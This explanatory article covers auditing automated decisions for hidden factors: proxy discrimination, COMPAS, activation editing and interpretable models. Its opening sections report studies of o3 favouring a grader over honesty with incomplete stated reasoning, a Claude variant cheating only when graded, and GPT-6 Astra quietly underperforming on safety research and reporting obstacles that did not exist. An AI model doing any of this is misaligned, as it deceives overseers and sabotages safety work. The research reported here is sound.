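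reward-seeking gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

with the users, or the developer, always on the opposite side. The opposition matters because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right one.

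They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to finish the work. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on harmless matters of style, while results changed little in comparisons that left the grader out. It is therefore unlikely that the trend arose only because later versions absorbed the documents better.

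In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but discussed it in only 30–32%, so their stated reasoning was incomplete. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure what changes the behaviour instead of counting how often the models admit to reward-seeking. Their results cover mostly programming tasks and models without the safety training a released model would get.

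Reward-seeking may also depend on whether a task looks graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. This model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on other tasks, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. If that pattern holds more widely, a lending model could behave differently in an audit than with customers.

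### Less work, and no reason given

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. To test this, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capabilities versions, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

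According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), the gap fell from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI excluded open refusals. It fell only to 4.7 when OpenAI excluded the attempts whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help, but to 0.75 when it excluded every attempt whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. So the reasoning often contained a trace of what was going on, but seldom the decision itself. This is an association, and the doubts may not themselves have caused the gap.

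The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found one grader that, in certain tests, scored quietly doing less than asked above both openly refusing and fully completing the task. Such an incentive could teach a model to do less without saying so, but OpenAI could not show that this grader was responsible. It also suspected a set of training examples, because subtracting their effect from the finished model closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour.

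The exact cause is still unknown. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, because telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's review of Astra's reasoning found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research or conceal abilities, but IT之家 reports that the company cannot entirely rule out motives that never appeared in that reasoning.

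## How can reliance on a hidden factor be found?

An investigator can look for a hidden factor without relying on a post-hoc explanation or the model's stated reasons. If she can submit invented applications, she can change one fact and see whether the decision changes, as in the hiring audits. Often the vendor won't let her, or she doesn't know which fact to change. She may still be able to use records of past decisions, the model's code or the activity inside a neural network.

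### Comparing scores with outcomes

Distill-and-Compare, the method of Tan and colleagues, needs the least access, because the auditor never has to run the model being audited. She needs only records of past cases that show each person's score, what later happened to that person, and at least some of the inputs. She trains two readable models on the same inputs, a *mimic model* that predicts the scores and an *outcome model* that predicts what really happened. The scores were supposed to predict the outcomes, so an input that matters much more in one model than in the other is worth investigating.

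Both models take the form

prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

where each h is a curve that shows how much one input adds. (Extra terms can cover pairs of inputs.) To compare how the two models treat age, the auditor subtracts one age curve from the other and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. She may first have to rescale the scores so that both models use the same units.

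Suppose she audits the lender that deleted ethnicity, and her records show each applicant's debt, district, shopping and ethnic group. She gets these weights:

| Input | Mimic model (scores) | Outcome model (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2 | 2 |
| Lives in the district | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shops at the chain | 0.9 | 0 |
| Belongs to the group | 0 | 3 |

From the mimic model alone, ethnicity would seem to play no part. The comparison shows that the district and the chain affect the scores but not the losses, and that ethnicity affects the losses but not the scores. One would expect this pattern if the district and the chain were proxies for ethnicity.

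Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a simple formula for how likely someone stopped by the New York police was to have a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs zero weight. This was an easy test because the formula has the same additive form as the mimic model.

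The other was a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The department published 16 facts about each person and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused facts too, so they contained information the score could have used. Together, these results support the department's account of its inputs, but the eight inputs could still act as proxies for race, as the district did for ethnicity.

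The auditor also doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. In the outcome model for LendingClub's loans, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later loans. The effect was much weaker in LendingClub's own scores, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model.

### The dispute over COMPAS

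The most disputed subject of such audits is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score used throughout the American criminal justice system to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its creator, Northpointe, calculates it from 137 questionnaire items and keeps the full formula secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that COMPAS came from years of sociological research, not machine learning. But a secret formula leaves defendants with the same problem as an unreadable model. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form, and he couldn't get the decision changed without showing that the error had affected his score, which he had no way to do.

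ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) sets out the analysis of records from Broward County, Florida, behind the news organisation's report that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The evidence was that the score's error rates differed by race and that, in a regression, black defendants had higher scores than white defendants after allowing for age, sex and criminal history.

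Northpointe replied that the score predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race, according to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020). *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown bias.

A risk score's labels can predict reoffending equally well for two racial groups even when its error rates differ greatly between them. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 30% of people labelled low-risk. Suppose also that each group has 1,000 people, and that 600 in the first and 300 in the second are labelled high-risk. Among people who don't reoffend, 240 of 520 (46%) in the first group were labelled high-risk, compared with 120 of 610 (20%) in the second.

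Unequal error rates also don't show which factor caused them. Rudin and colleagues found that, by ProPublica's measure, a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS. Black defendants in the Broward County data tend to be younger than white ones, and younger people reoffend more often.

When Tan and colleagues applied Distill-and-Compare to the same records, the mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for prior offences but different effects for race. The mimic model gave black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes justified. It also overstated the risk for women and understated it for men. It predicted a low risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, although the outcome model's estimates were highest for the young. Some of these groups were small, as only 19% of the defendants were women and 3% were between 18 and 20.

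### When the records are incomplete

The mimic models imitated COMPAS poorly. Their typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 defendants to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the main problem was probably missing inputs rather than too few defendants.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for reliance on a hidden factor. Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drug use, which also help to predict reoffending, and the auditor's records lack them. Both of her models will then tend to make larger errors for the same people, so their errors will be correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, including LendingClub's, it was never above 0.03.

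Missing inputs change what the weights mean. If the lender's auditor has no data on the district or the chain, her mimic model will give ethnicity a weight of 1.02, because members of the group score that much higher on average than non-members. She can conclude that the group's scores are higher, but not that the lender's model uses ethnicity as an input.

Rudin and colleagues object on these grounds to every attempt to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's limited data, since an explanation will attribute the effect of unrecorded answers to any recorded input correlated with them, such as age. They tried instead to isolate the effect of age. Someone with no criminal history should have the lowest possible score for his age, so the lowest scores at each age should show what age alone contributes. According to COMPAS's documentation, these scores should have formed a straight line. Instead, the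 raw scores (before conversion to the 1–10 scale) fell by about 0.056 points per year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. ProPublica's regression assumed a straight line, so it may have attributed part of the effect of being young to being black.

They then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history and age, with and without race. Their data contained none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. They expected these items to correlate strongly with race, so if the items mattered a lot, adding race should have improved the predictions noticeably. Adding race lowered the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

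Even weak reliance may matter to a defendant. If two groups were equally large, a gap of about 0.24 points between them would be enough to produce an improvement of that size. For someone under 33, that gap has the same effect as being about four years younger. The reconstruction rests on assumptions about the formula that only its owner can check.

Distill-and-Compare can miss a hidden factor even when the records are complete. If the outcomes are biased and the scores reproduce the bias, the mimic and outcome models will agree. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs would have passed, because its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. The test for missing inputs detects only inputs that help predict the outcome. If an employer's score rewarded long hair, which is unrelated to performance, and the auditor had no data on hair, the mimic model would make errors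 because of it but the outcome model would not. The two models' errors would not be correlated, so the test would not detect the missing input.

### Searching the code for proxies

An auditor who has the model's code can search it for proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program and splits it into a component, such as a check for whether someone lives in certain postcodes, and the rest of the program, which uses the component's result. The program makes *proxy use* of a protected attribute if some component is associated with the attribute and also influences the decision.

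If X is the component's result and Z is the protected attribute, then

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H measures uncertainty. H(X | Z), for example, is how uncertain X remains once Z is known. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Moderate values on this scale can mean a strong link. In the lender's data, 75% of people in the district belong to the ethnic group, compared with 25% of people elsewhere, and the association is only 0.10.

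The formula requires prediction in both directions because a one-way test would flag almost every model. With enough inputs, a model can nearly always predict a protected attribute from all of them together. To measure the component's influence, the auditor replaces its result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random. The influence is the probability that this changes the decision.

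This approach can find discrimination that comparing approval rates would miss. In a variant of one of the paper's examples, a bank offers loans to people in mainly white postcodes who want them, and to people in mainly black postcodes who have shown little interest in them. If half the people in each area want a loan, the same share of each group gets an offer, but many of the black people offered a loan will turn it down. The component that sorts postcodes is strongly associated with race, and changing its result reverses the decision.

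Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a proxy, once found, is acceptable. They trained a model on 125 Japanese credit applications without gender as an input, and the model first tested whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the model's final decisions were (0.005), but a lender could defend asking about it.

If someone judges a proxy unacceptable, the repair works as follows:

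1. List the expressions in and immediately around the offending component.
2. For each one, find the constant that could replace it with the least loss of accuracy.
3. Keep only the replacements that bring the proxy's association or influence below a chosen limit.
4. Of these, make the replacement that preserves the most accuracy, and repeat until no unacceptable proxy remains.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from census data, as a bank might do to approve loans. They had removed gender from the data, but the tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that split and replaced a later one, based on education, with a constant. This greatly reduced the influence of relationship status on the result. The repair requires the model's code but not the original training procedure,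 and it usually makes the model less accurate.

Finding nothing in this search shows only that no single component exceeds the chosen limits, so the search could miss the lender's thirty weak proxies. If a model adds up its inputs, the search can treat several terms as one component, but thirty terms form too many combinations to check.

The result also depends on how the code is written. Datta and colleagues wanted a definition that met four conditions:

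- A model that uses the attribute directly counts as using it.
- It still counts if a perfect substitute, calculated from other inputs, replaces the attribute.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute does not count.

They proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four, so their definition refers to the code. Two programs that make identical decisions can therefore get different verdicts. A developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program, so the method assumes that the developer cooperates.

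### Adding background knowledge

Sonna and Grastien look for proxies in the explanation of a single decision, such as the one about the German borrower Yahya. Their method finds a minimal explanation by removing the facts about an applicant one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether anyone who shares the remaining facts could get a different decision, and if so, it puts the fact back. The model must be in a form that logic software can analyse. Sonna and Grastien used a very small neural network with ten yes/no inputs.

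They then combine the explanation with *background knowledge*, meaning rules that hold for every real applicant, such as "all single people who want a car loan are men." If the explanation and these rules together imply the applicant's gender, the explanation counts as proxy discrimination.

This depends heavily on the background knowledge. Sonna and Grastien prove that if none of it mentions the protected attribute, the method cannot identify any proxies, so a clean result may only mean that nobody has written down the relevant link. The link must also have no exceptions. In the lender's data, 90% of people who live in the district and shop at the chain belong to the ethnic group, so the method would ignore this link. A rule drawn from a small dataset can also be wrong. In their appendix, Sonna and Grastien analyse an applicant called Hawa, a single woman who wants a loan for a car, which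 is an impossible combination under the rule.

Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the decision was fair either. Sonna and Grastien also ask whether a comparable woman would get the same result. They pair Yahya's explanation with one for women who match him on age, savings and the duration of their last credit, but are not single. The model approves these women too, so Sonna and Grastien call his decision biased but fair. A person still has to decide which men and women are comparable, because this can't be determined by logic alone.

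### Editing race and gender inside a language model

Researchers who have a large language model itself can look for a hidden factor in its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text at each layer of the network. Searching through the model's components is impractical because it has no line of code for "lives in the district". Some concepts seem to correspond to a *direction* in the activations, so that moving the activations one way along it strengthens the concept and moving them the other way weakens it.

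In the hiring experiments described earlier, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race, and another for gender, in this way:

1. Run the model on invented texts about decisions, such as hiring or credit, that signal White people in one set and Black people in the other.
2. Average the activations for each set at each layer.
3. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction u of length 1.
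4. Find b, the point on that direction halfway between the two averages.

When the model later reads a real résumé, the researchers change every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the average position is 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, every activation moves to 2. Whatever lies at right angles to the direction stays the same. If the gap between otherwise identical candidates then disappears, the model was probably relying on information along that direction.

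The edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points in four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It worked with different companies and instructions, and when a college was the only clue to race. This is good evidence that the models used their internal information about race.

The edit reduced general performance more in some models than in others. On MMLU, a broad exam, it lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, but it lowered the scores of two Gemma-3 models by 1.1 and 3.7. In settings where there was no bias before the edit, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that only rents a commercial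 model cannot use it.

### Does the edit work on other prompts?

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got less encouraging results. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications in which only the name suggested race. They searched for a group of directions, called a *subspace*, rather than a single direction. Copying that part of the activations from one applicant to another should have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For Gemma, the best subspace matched the effect of a name swap about 85% of the time.

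To remove the bias, they replaced that part of the model's activations for each applicant with the average across races. They measured bias, on a scale from 0 to 50, by how much decisions varied across four races when the qualifications were the same. The table shows the results for Gemma, using a subspace learned from university applications written as ordinary prose.

| Where they used the subspace | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
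|---|---|---|---|
| University applications in prose | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 |
| Job applications | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 |
| University applications as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 |
| University applications that state race | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 |

The edit also reduced bias in job applications. With a bulleted list, though, bias fell mainly because the model rejected almost everyone. When the application stated the person's race, averaging all the activations at that layer reduced bias about as much as averaging the race subspace, so little of the reduction was specific to that subspace. The edit carried over even less well in LLaMA.

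These results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because the experiments differ in several ways. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models and edited one layer, only at the end of the prompt, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer throughout the text. Nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Until someone does, employers should retest an edit whenever they change the format of their prompts, and check acceptance rates as well as gaps between groups.

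Researchers can also mistake the damage an edit does for evidence that the model relied on the targeted factor. When Nguyen and Tan removed a random subspace of the same size, Gemma rejected every applicant and its bias score fell to zero. A change in decisions after an edit is therefore informative only if a random edit of similar size doesn't produce the same change.

### Information that the outputs don't show

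In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for bias that affects a model's activations but not its visible behaviour. They found a direction for expertise in those activations by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by beginners. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise raised the share of job candidates it accepted from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%.

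The paper reports that applicants' positions along this direction differed by demographic group even though hiring rates did not. If so, a model could pass an audit of its decisions and still contain an association that a different prompt might bring out. But the evidence for race and gender is weak. In a related experiment on career questions, the paper's text describes racial differences in the expertise score, while a note on the same results reports no significant differences by race or gender. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction predicted that model's ordinary decisions poorly.

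Failing to find a factor inside a model is also weak evidence that the factor is absent. The model may represent race in a way that no single direction captures, or its representation may vary with the kind of prompt. Researchers find only the attributes they look for. Karvonen and Marks looked for contrasts between Black and White and between male and female, so their edit was not designed to affect bias about age or disability.

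### Tracing the bias to training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 language models to choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's gender, race and disability status stated on the résumé. The models that had been through *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and norms, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

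For ten of these models, the researchers could also test the version from before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Comparing versions of the same model gives strong evidence that post-training caused these changes. However, the earlier versions barely responded to anything on the résumé, and post-training also made the effects of qualifications three to five times as large. The larger advantages and penalty may therefore partly reflect the models learning to do the task.

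Wang and colleagues then looked inside the open model Olmo-3-32B by changing one demographic label on a résumé and measuring how far this moved the activations towards choosing that candidate. At the final layer, post-training had shifted the effect by +0.27 for women and +0.44 for Black candidates, but by −0.08 for disabled candidates, which matched the pattern in the decisions.

The training data may explain the penalty against disabled candidates. Among about 110,000 safety examples used to post-train Olmo-3, examples supporting equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This is a correlation across three groups in one family of models. To show that the imbalance causes the penalty, researchers would have to add the missing examples, retrain the model and see whether the penalty changes.

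## Would a simpler, readable model solve the problem?

Every method of finding a hidden factor takes a lot of work and can still miss it. Rudin would rather avoid the search by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She has built risk models for hospitals, courts, lenders and an electricity network, and writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

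Part of Rudin's argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one. A limited set of records isn't enough to identify a single best rule. Random forests and neural networks often do about equally well on the same table of data, although they work very differently, which suggests that the set is large. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof, and finding the simple model can be computationally hard.

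Two models in the set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant, so accuracy alone can't justify refusing her. Whoever picks the model needs another reason to choose it, and readability is a good one.

Readable models are also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, 73% of 130-question forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of three-question forms. A judge who can see how a risk score is calculated can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it.

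### Scoring systems, rule lists and additive models

A *scoring system* adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Having two or more prior arrests adds one point, and a longer arrest record adds another. A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance and being 18 to 24 on release also add one point each, while being 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a predicted risk of 73.1%. If he were 30, he would score 1, and his predicted risk would be 50.0%.

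Doctors have long written such scores by hand. Here an algorithm chose the points by searching for the whole numbers that minimized the sum of the loss and a penalty for each input used.

A *rule list* is a chain of conditions that the user checks in order. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
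2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm includes a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list in under a minute.

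A *generalised additive model* adds up a separate curve for each input, as the mimic models in Distill-and-Compare do. For a yes/no outcome, it takes this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned in training that can take almost any shape. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of p, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the right-hand side adds up to. If the model includes terms for pairs of inputs, developers can draw them as coloured grids.

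In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other terms sum to zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

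The data for that model came from an American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line.

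The project also tried a method that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without that care.

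The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women might have received unusually intensive treatment, and the network might rate them as low-risk too. The researchers decided the network was too dangerous to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

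Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project, with 46 inputs each, and tested it on another 4,352. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but the model had a separate term for asthma that anyone could see. The researchers point out that an expert can delete such a term or redraw it. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure) and the 86-year-old with a high fever has asthma. Her predicted risk is 24%. Deleting the term raises her risk to 30%, and changing the term to +0.3 raises it to 37%.

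Editing the term is safer than deleting the input and retraining, because the other curves stay as they are and can't take over the input's influence. But doctors have to supply the new value, because the records include too few patients with asthma who went without intensive care to estimate it.

The model also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120, and the data turned out to contain no patients in that range. Staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as 0.

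Caruana (2022) later noted that the uncorrected model suits health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get. Patients with asthma do die less often under that care. The asthma term is still dangerous when the model is used for another purpose, so a reader has to know what the model is for as well as what it computes.

### The price in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with black boxes on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUC for each.

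| Model | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did best on the first task and nearly tied with boosted trees on the second. But the model for the second task has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will read them all. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk. These numbers are exact, unlike LIME's estimates, but a list of the top six could still leave out thirty small proxies.

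Rudin gives two more examples. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. An additive model predicted just as well and won a prize. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Studying the results and correcting the data improved performance more, and in the end the most accurate models were simple.

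*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate.

A very simple model can still be much less accurate than a complex one. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) predicted credit card repayment from 518 inputs. A linear regression on five of them had an average squared error of 0.1103, 18% higher than that of boosted trees. This doesn't contradict the hospital results, because a five-input regression is far more limited than an additive model that can use every input.

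All this evidence concerns data in tables. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) accepts that careful modelling can narrow the gap, but notes that deep networks greatly outperform other models on images and text. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the gap on text is probably wider now. An employer could turn each résumé into a table of facts and give that to a readable model, much as Rudin's team turned engineers' written repair notes into inputs. But if a language model extracts the facts, part of the decision is still made inside a black box.

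Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model does equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. People could then compare measured accuracy for each use instead of arguing about accuracy in general. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for every prediction from a rule that fits on a card.

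### Readable rules with proxies in them

The formula the lender used after deleting ethnicity, 2x + 1.5p + 0.9q + 0.3, is inherently interpretable. Anyone can see that living in the district (p) and shopping at the chain (q) count against an applicant, but the formula doesn't show that they stand in for her ethnic group. The CORELS list has the same weakness. It openly uses sex, which a critic can object to, but it also uses prior offences, which depend partly on where the police look.

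Readable models help when the proxies are many and weak. Suppose the lender adds a penalty of 0.01 for every input the model uses, and that half of all applicants have each proxy, independently of the others. Dropping the district would raise the average squared error by 1.5² × 0.25, or about 0.56, which is more than the penalty, so the district stays in the model. Dropping one of the thirty weak proxies, each with a weight of 0.09, would raise the error by only 0.002, so the penalty removes all thirty. These are the proxies an auditor would have the most trouble finding, and the strong one remains where she can see it and ask about it.

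Someone using a readable model still has to notice its mistakes. Grote cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that people struggle to do this even with quite simple models because there is too much information to take in.

### When leaving things out hurts the disadvantaged

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, describe a college that simplifies its admissions by no longer reading essays. Suppose that 200 applicants have the same grades, and that half of them come from poorly funded schools. Applicants with strong essays go on to average 90 in their degrees and the others average 60, whichever school they attended. Strong essays come from 60 of the 100 applicants from well-funded schools and 30 of the 100 from poorly funded ones. (The numbers are invented.)

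While the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's school doesn't improve its predictions. Once it stops reading them, its best prediction for all 200 applicants is 73.5, and the school becomes informative because applicants from well-funded schools average 78 and the others average 69. A college that cares only about results now has a reason to mark down applicants from poorly funded schools, including the 30 who write well. If it isn't allowed to consider the school, it has the same reason to use anything that reveals the school, such as a postcode.

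Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a rule ignores group membership and lumps together people with different prospects, provided one group has fewer of the most promising applicants. They link it to "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see the record may have relied more on race.

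They also prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule admits better applicants on average and a larger share of disadvantaged ones. Suppose a college has 100 places. If it picks at random among applicants with the same grades, those admitted average 73.5, and half come from poorly funded schools. If it instead reads the essays of the applicants from poorly funded schools, admits the 30 strong writers, and fills the other places at random from the remaining applicants, the average rises to 76.4 and the share from poorly funded schools rises to 59%.

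The improved rule ignores equally good essays from well-funded schools. If the groups were races instead of kinds of school, it might well be illegal. The theorem is also not an argument for an ordinary black box, which would use everyone's essays. With 90 places, it would admit exactly the 90 strong writers. Only a third of those admitted would come from poorly funded schools, compared with half under the simple rule.

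The theorems also assume that people with the same inputs have equal prospects, whatever their group, and that the college measures success correctly. They apply to rules that sort people into categories and give everyone in a category the category's average, as decision trees do. They don't cover an additive model that uses every input, because it can give almost everyone a different score.

### A regulator and a lender

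Blattner and colleagues treat transparency as a problem of conflicting interests between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator also wants something else, such as similar scores for different racial groups, but can't understand the lender's whole model. She sees only a short description of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few inputs.

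The regulator has two options. She can require a model as simple as the description, which gives her full control but loses information. Or she can allow any model whose description matches the numbers she sets, which leaves the rest of the model to the lender. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, the second option is better for her if

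error in describing (lender's ideal model − regulator's ideal model) < error in describing the regulator's ideal model

She should allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to describe than the model she would prefer. In this framework, requiring full transparency is worthwhile only if the two sides disagree a lot or simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones.

They also prove that the description should focus on the disagreement. Most tools instead pick the inputs that account for most of the variation in the scores. A company worried about bias against women in its hiring model might then learn how the model treats a college degree, when it needed to know how the model treats gaps in employment. For a regulator concerned with racial gaps, the best inputs to examine are those that best predict race.

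They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files, using names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. No model took minority status as an input. Each description covered five inputs, and the simulated lender approved everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The gap in the table is the approval rate for non-minority applicants minus the rate for minority applicants.

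| Model | Approval gap (points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five inputs, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five inputs, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted description was more accurate than either readable model and had a smaller gap. In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the model would predict repayment in a recession. The complex model with a targeted description again outperformed the readable model she would have chosen, both in a recession and outside one.

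The near-zero gap depends on the 85% cut-off. Average predicted repayment still differed by 4 percentage points between the groups, down from 10, so another cut-off might give a larger gap. The readable models were also among the simplest possible, and an additive model might have done much better. The description helps only the regulator, who needs the data to work out what numbers to demand, and a refused applicant learns nothing from it about her own case.

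### Partly readable models in medicine

Grote doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace a good deep network for reading scans. He sees more promise in what he calls moderate interpretability, which combines a deep network with a readable part. One such design, BagNets, scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so a doctor can see how much each patch contributed. It performed nearly as well as the leading networks on a standard collection of photographs.

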